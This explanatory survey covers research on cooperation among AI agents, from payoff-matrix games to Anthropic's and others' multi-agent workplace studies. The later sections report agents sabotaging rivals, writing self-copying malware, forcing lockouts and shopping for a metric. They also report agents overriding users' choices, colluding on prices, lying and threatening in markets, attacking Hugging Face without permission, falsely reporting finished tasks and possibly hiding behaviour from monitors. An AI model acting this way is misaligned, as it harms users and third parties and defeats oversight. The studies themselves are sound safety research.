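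Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk, so the stated goal caused most of the change. Much of the apparent generosity probably came from the models guessing at an objective that the prompt had left out. But even with a clear goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk. A player very afraid of losing everything might pay 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but fear cannot explain paying when there is no risk.

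When asked separately which plan paid more on average at each level of risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. But in the game, they paid almost the same amount at every level. GPT-4 had similarly predicted that its partner would alternate, but didn't act on that prediction.

One model also had a weakness that did not show when it played with copies of itself. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly 2 units each round and never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a shortfall. Grok 4.20 instead wasted money by continuing to pay after the pool was full. The tests used ten games in each condition and one model per developer, so these results may not extend to the developers' other models.

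### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten does not change which move is the best reply to each of the other player's moves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models played copies of themselves in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games.

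Cooperation changed substantially with the size of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models. The team also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told they were cooperative.

The effect of payoff size also depended on the language, but faulty prompts may explain part of this. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, while the English prompt told it to minimise its penalty. Comparing payoff sizes within one language avoids this problem, and is enough to show that a single payoff table cannot establish how cooperative a model is.

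### Reasoning and talk as well as choices

Two models can make the same move for different reasons. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored 11 models separately on their choices, written reasoning and messages in 24 games, which 50 people also played. In the hardest group of games, which involved hidden information and persuasion, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 94 for its reasoning, 78 for its choices and 58 for its messages. GPT-5.1 scored between 84 and 86 on all three. The team calls DeepSeek's pattern "overthink-undercommunicate" and found it in the other models built for long reasoning.

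Some models scored higher than people on outcomes, but people's choices, reasons and messages were more consistent with one another. Xie and colleagues also looked for models that cooperated while reasoning about how to exploit their partner later. Such a plan would not show in the outcomes alone, and a model might leave it out of its written reasoning.

A further weakness of the reasoning scores is that Claude Opus 4.5, which assigned them, was also one of the 11 models tested. Longer reasoning also gives the judge more to reward, whether or not it led to a better move.

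### More cooperative than people, or free-riders?

Published results seem to contradict each other. Fontana and colleagues (2025) found that earlier models were especially forgiving compared with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two other teams reported the same year that reasoning made models greedier, and one described reasoning models as free-riders in public goods games, where everyone shares what some contribute. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites all three studies, and its own results complicate the claim that reasoning makes models greedier.

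Researchers told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, each played once. The five newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Models that run both with and without written reasoning allow a more direct test of whether reasoning causes defection. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected either way. In Affonso's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time. These comparisons are good evidence that reasoning at the moment of choice does not cause these models to defect. Reasoning could still contribute through training, because, as Tewolde and colleagues speculate, developers may now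 train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

Training must account for much of the difference between models that get identical prompts. Affonso credits Claude's cooperation to Anthropic's method, which trains models on written principles. But developers also differ in data, model size and much else, and nobody has varied the method alone. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent, so the developer doesn't reliably predict how cooperative a model will be.

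Prompt wording can matter just as much. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had models bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points in total. If the two bids are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first player's profit is

$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2} - x_1.$$

In equilibrium, both players bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. Models told to consider only the current round moved towards the equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over ten rounds approached the better result, but they were also told that lower bids would help everyone and that they should punish a partner who exploited them. The experiment shows that models can follow a cooperative plan, but gives little reason to think they would have found it themselves.

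GPT-5.2 shows how much these conditions can affect a model's behaviour. It defected in the one-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, but nearly always opened by cooperating with people in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated game. The same model can therefore be a "free-rider" in one game and "nicer than people" in another.

### Changing the game

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. In theory, each can support cooperation in equilibrium, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. The table shows the models' average payoff, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the team simulated a population in which more successful models became more common.

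| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with each partner's record visible | 0.32 | not tested |
| The same, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst, and the extra records made it worse still, although in theory they should help by letting a player distinguish someone who defected out of greed from someone who was punishing a cheat. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a player had little to gain from a good reputation.

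A mediator is a trusted program that chooses moves for the players who ask it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could be set to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating and defecting give the same result. So delegating is never worse than defecting, but GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate.

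Contracts worked best in the initial mix. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that anyone who defects must give the other player 3 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out. The usual prisoner's dilemma then becomes the following game.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Anna defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Anna now gets 3 points by cooperating, whatever Ben does, and at most 2 by defecting. The payment removes greed, since exploiting a cooperator brings 2 points instead of 5. It also removes fear, because a player who cooperates alone gets 3 points instead of nothing. Any payment above 2 points would be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Both players have a reason to sign the contract, because they can expect 3 points each with it and 1 each without it.

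Once a contract is in force, a player doesn't have to predict what the other will do, which may be why less capable models coped better with contracts than with mediators. The models also had to write the contracts and vote on them, and one sound proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did.

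The gains weren't always shared equally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. The experiment's software also tracked every move and collected every payment, whereas outside a laboratory someone has to detect a breach and make the offender pay.

The near-perfect scores after selection also need caution, because they come from populations in which models that used the arrangements badly had become rare. A public marketplace may not be able to remove such models.

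### Training models to cooperate

Developers can also change the model rather than the game. Tewolde and colleagues cite two projects from 2025 that further trained language models to make more moral or cooperative choices. They object that this works only if owners choose to use the cooperative version, a problem shared by the guilt term in Hughes and colleagues' programs. If developers instead train each model separately to earn points in one-round dilemmas, the models will tend to learn to defect.

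The result of training depends heavily on which other players a model is compared with. In any one group playing Huynh and colleagues' climate game, the player who pays least keeps most. When the team used the game's results to simulate a population of six, in which players copied those who earned more, Qwen3-235B spread most. At a risk of 90 per cent, these selected populations reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In a population of 30, split across many groups, the reliable Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk.

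A related 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, which Huynh's team cites, applied selection to the models' instructions. The instructions shifted towards defection when individuals competed, but stayed cooperative when whole groups competed. A developer who rewards an agent for beating the others in its group may therefore be training it to free-ride.

### Familiar games and imaginary points

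These experiments are a good way to find out what shifts a model's choices within a game because, as in the simulations, researchers can change one sentence, payoff or partner at a time and keep the rest the same. When Claude Haiku's payments at zero risk fall from 18 units to almost nothing after one statement is added, the statement is very probably the cause.

These results are weaker evidence about how models behave outside the games. Models have read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and labelling the choices with neutral letters doesn't disguise its payoffs. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in that game, perhaps because it is simple or common in their training data. In the less famous stag hunt, GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium. Akata and colleagues retold their games as a cooking competition and a joint project, and GPT-4 behaved as before.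 This rules out an effect of the original wording, but GPT-4 could still have recognised the payoffs.

The points are also worth nothing to the model. People who played against GPT-4 received a penny for each point, while GPT-4 could learn what mattered only from its prompt. An agent that buys supplies has longer instructions, tools that let it do more than choose between F and J, and an owner who bears the losses. Its owner could still run the same games before and after switching to a new model. A fall in cooperation from 50 to 6 per cent would be a good reason to try the new model on some real orders first, but it would not predict how the agent will treat suppliers.

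## Observation: AI agents that share a workplace or a market

An agent at work has many more options than F and J. It can lock another agent out of a computer or rewrite its files, and its instructions may conflict with those of other agents. Researchers study these situations by giving groups of agents real tools and a job, then observing what happens.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports several studies of this kind. All the agents ran on versions of Claude. Anthropic set up the situations but let the agents work out how to deal with each other.

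### Sharing out the work

Agents work together most easily when none of them depends on another's results. In one study, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and could exchange advice on a forum. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws and generated 6.5 million tokens.

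The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found about three. But roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, the two methods seemed comparable. Much of the swarm's advantage probably came from its freedom to choose where to look, so the study provides little evidence that talking to each other helped the agents.

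Building software together is harder, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent proposed changes to shared code, and the swarm could merge them. Anthropic measured the share of proposals that the swarm merged and how much the typical agent worked on the same files as others.

This second score is near 0 for an agent that keeps to its own files and near 1 for one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files. For example, an agent scores 0.08 if it wrote all of one file and a tenth of another of the same length, and 0.5 if it wrote half of each.

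Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the study, worked on the same files, but their changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them. In swarms of 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because the typical agent touched almost no files that another agent was writing. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and shared a fair amount of work.

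Human programmers also divide up code to stay out of each other's way, so keeping to separate files isn't always a fault. It is a fault if the parts don't fit together, which neither of Anthropic's measures can detect. All the swarms, including those using Sonnet 5, produced bad games with baffling controls. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference.

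Changes from different agents can also merge without triggering a warning and still fail when combined, so a high merge rate is only weak evidence of cooperation. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives the example of one agent writing a function that returns a list while another agent's code expects the data in a different form. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) detects such failures by running hidden tests on the combined code.

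*CooperBench* (2026) measures the effect of poor coordination more directly. Its 600 or more tasks each require two new features that may interfere with each other. Success rates were on average 30 per cent lower when two agents built one feature each than when a single agent did the same work without needing to coordinate. The result dates from January 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Copies that make the same choice

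Copies of one model often behave alike. This helps when they need to make the same choice, such as which convention to follow, but causes trouble when they need to make different choices. In one of Anthropic's swarms, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate working versions of the code the same name.

A more wasteful case involved a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that submitted requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. As with the commuters who all choose the bridge, a tactic that works for one agent fails when everyone uses it.

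Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and some will not be Claude models. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but whether this works depends on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

### Facts that don't change the group's decision

Even agents with a common goal and plenty of time to talk can reach the wrong decision. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ben's favour, and each knows a different point in Anna's favour, so they all start out preferring Ben. But between them they know four points in Anna's favour, which makes her the better choice if all the points matter equally.

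Researchers call this a hidden profile. Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 such decisions per model, about matters such as hiring, investment and buying property. The groups discussed the options and then voted. A majority voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time in Mythos 5 groups, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time in the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

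The models could therefore weigh the evidence when they had it, and most of the loss arose in the discussion. All the groups except those using Mythos 5 did worse than chance, because the facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in separate simulations, where a majority could sway a group's decision even when the agent in charge of the discussion had initially opposed the majority's view.

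Agents can also trust others too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could discover this only by noticing that that source's reports contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

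Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting in general would help with hidden profiles but make them easier to deceive. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so improving one skill doesn't have to damage the other. An agent can decide how much to trust a source based on that source's record.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based one study on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents shared a server, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. Each run lasted four hours and used three copies of the same model.

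The situation resembles a game of Chicken with three drivers. Each agent can finish its task if the others give way, but if none does, the server may become unusable. Whichever model they used, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down competing programs and disguised their own. Some wrote malware that could copy itself.

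Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run could end by force, when one agent locked the others out, by passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce that all three accepted. The rest were unsettled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious software and asked for a person to decide. Some also left written apologies.

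The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. Anthropic reports that its Mythos models often succeeded in locking other agents out before resolving the conflict. Such a lockout would still have disrupted the work of anyone who needed the server in the meantime. The figure is good evidence that Mythos 5 can end a fight with copies of itself, but it doesn't show how often the model avoids starting one.

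### Whether settling by contest was a good compromise

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best version. In one of these runs, the agent using Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

This is arguably reasonable, because the three tasks were incompatible and at least two users would be disappointed whatever happened. Suppose a program in the language a user asked for is worth 10 points to that user, a working program in another language is worth 4, and a wrecked server is worth nothing. A contest gives one user 10 points and the other two 4 each, so all three do better than if the agents fight until the server fails and everyone gets 0.

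How the agents choose the winner matters too. If each has an equal chance, every user can expect 6 points, and the product of their gains is $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$. If one agent is certain to win, the product is $10 \times 4 \times 4 = 160$. The contest in Anthropic's example may have been closer to the second case. The Rust agent noted in its reasoning that its language would probably win, looked for measures that would seem neutral, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

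A more basic objection is that the losing agents gave up a choice that belonged to their users. If a company's programmers know only Go, one of the languages that lost, a faster program in Rust may be useless to them. The agents could not have learned this from a speed test, and nobody had authorised them to use one to choose the project's language.

A contest is clearly better than sabotage, and it may be the best option when a decision is urgent and no user can be reached. But when the agents can ask, a contest is a poor substitute for letting the people concerned decide. The agents could still have run the tests and presented the results to their users as a proposal.

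Agents can also err by sticking too closely to their instructions. Huang and colleagues found that their simulated agents tended to carry on with assigned tasks when circumstances changed, without asking for clarification. A good agent would limit how hard it fights for an instruction and would get permission before abandoning it.

### Agents that keep prices high

Customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate on prices. Economists often study this with the Bertrand game, in which each seller sets a price. In its simplest version, the products are identical and customers all buy from the cheapest seller. Any seller can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so in a single-round game the price falls to about what the product costs to supply.

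Repetition changes this, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose $n$ sellers keep the price high and share a total profit of $M$ per round. One who undercuts the others earns nearly $M$ once, but then a price war leaves everyone with no profit. If $\delta$ is again the value now of a point earned in the next round, keeping the price high is at least as good if

$$\frac{M}{n(1-\delta)} \ge M, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

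$\delta$ must be at least 0.5 with two sellers and at least 0.875 with eight. Collusion should therefore be harder with more sellers, but patient sellers can still sustain it.

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents with the same costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

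Concern about pricing software predates language models. One early sign was the higher margins at German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also cites a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which programs learned to keep prices high through an older kind of reinforcement learning. Sceptics replied that such programs needed long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

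Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told the agents to pursue high long-term profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program. Prices still rose well above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

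To find out why, the team returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is strong evidence that such notes affect the agents' behaviour and that concern about retaliation helps keep prices up. According to a later version of the paper, the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

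High prices are not inevitable, however. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive range. Language models that set a price every round, after seeing the full record of their rival's prices, kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. But those that only occasionally updated their probabilities of choosing different prices, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive level.

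A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what makes prices rise. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but customers pay more whether or not the sellers have broken a law. These experiments show that agents can keep prices high without an agreement, but not how often this happens in real markets.

Telling agents to behave may not be enough. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion often failed when it remained profitable and nothing in the market prevented it. A company that owns all the agents can change the rules for all of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that no single organisation can do this when the agents belong to several. Sellers also have little reason to stop their agents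 colluding on prices, since they all profit from it.

### Two weeks with live users

Agents in real use also deal with people who want different things from them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents that ran day and night. Four of the agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, a shared chat service and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. The researchers could talk to them freely and were encouraged to try to make them fail.

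Some of the agents helped each other. An agent called Doug sent instructions for downloading research papers to another agent, Mira. The instructions failed because their machines had different software and the website blocked Mira's requests. Mira reported what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked.

The same two agents also shared a warning without prompting from the researchers. Someone had asked each of them to move a file, and Doug had refused while Mira had complied. When they saw each other's summaries, Doug said the request looked like an attempt to learn about their systems. Mira then said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues could not find the new rule in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

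Harmful advice could spread in the same way. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could edit later. Ash then sent the rules to another agent, although nobody had asked it to.

Agreement between agents could also create false confidence. Doug and Mira received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly rejected it, but they checked the claim by sending a question to one of the accounts the email described as stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. If the warning had been true, both would have made the same mistake.

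Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often they occur. They also ignored the software's security advice against letting several people use the same agent. People started most of the agents' actions, so the trial provides little evidence of what such agents would do if left alone. It does show that these failures can happen with real tools.

In a much more serious case, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face without permission over several days in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned about the agents' conduct while working at OpenAI for six days.

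### How training against one failure can feed another

Training agents to behave better in groups, the obvious response to failures like these, may have side effects. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that training against miscoordination, conflict or collusion can make one of the other two worse. The table lists his main examples.

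| How developers reward agents | What they hope to gain | What the agents may learn |
|---|---|---|
| For the success of the whole group | Better teamwork | To follow the group even when it misbehaves |
| For their own contribution to a shared task | More effort from each agent | To hide their work or claim credit for others' |
| For beating other agents | Resistance to exploitation | To deceive, threaten or form cartels |

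There is some evidence for the first and last of these. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part in the July incident by making them more likely to defer to others. Anthropic trained Claude to run a business and to resist hostile agents. In a simulated market, Claude then lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and this behaviour disappeared. The comparison can't show which kind was responsible, but it suggests that developers can cause collusion while trying to prevent exploitation.

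Mythos 5 also shows that the ability to reach agreement can be useful in one setting and unwelcome in another. Its copies nearly always reached a truce over the server, but according to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of the same model had coordinated in tests where they should have worked separately.

Adding another model to detect and penalise bad behaviour may not solve this. Anderson warns that if the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents may learn to do it more subtly, or collude to hide it from the monitoring model.

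These are reasons to expect side effects, but they may be worse for some models than for others. Sonnet 5 shared more work than Opus 4.8 without clashing as the older models did. Developers can look for such improvements only if they test for several failures at once. They should also put an agent that scores well on teamwork in a group that is doing something wrong, and give an agent that bargains hard a partner who offers a fair deal.

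### Real tools and missing controls

Watching agents at work can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a test. A researcher who reduced the dispute over the server to a payoff table might have allowed each agent to fight or give way, but probably not to hold a contest, or to apologise and restore a rival's access. When agents use real tools, researchers can also check what the agents say. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

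The causes of the agents' behavior are harder to work out. Sonnet 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in many ways, so Anthropic's comparison cannot show why one shared more code than the other. Fish and colleagues had better evidence of a cause because they could rerun the same market with different notes. Developers could do something similar with a workplace by restoring the computers to an earlier state and changing one instruction.

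Repeated runs provide reliable frequencies only for the situation the researchers set up. With 400 decisions, chance alone would usually move a result of 85 per cent by no more than about 3.5 percentage points either way. That range does not apply to groups of a different size, or to decisions in which the agents' owners disagree. For the live trial and the July incident, even the number of comparable cases in which nothing went wrong is unknown.

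Much of this evidence also comes from a developer testing its own models. Huang and colleagues' simulations independently support the findings on tacit collusion and the influence of majorities, but the results on the game-building swarms and the dispute over the server depend on Anthropic's account. Other researchers could repeat the dispute with agents from three different developers. This would also show whether Mythos 5 can reach a truce with an agent that keeps fighting.
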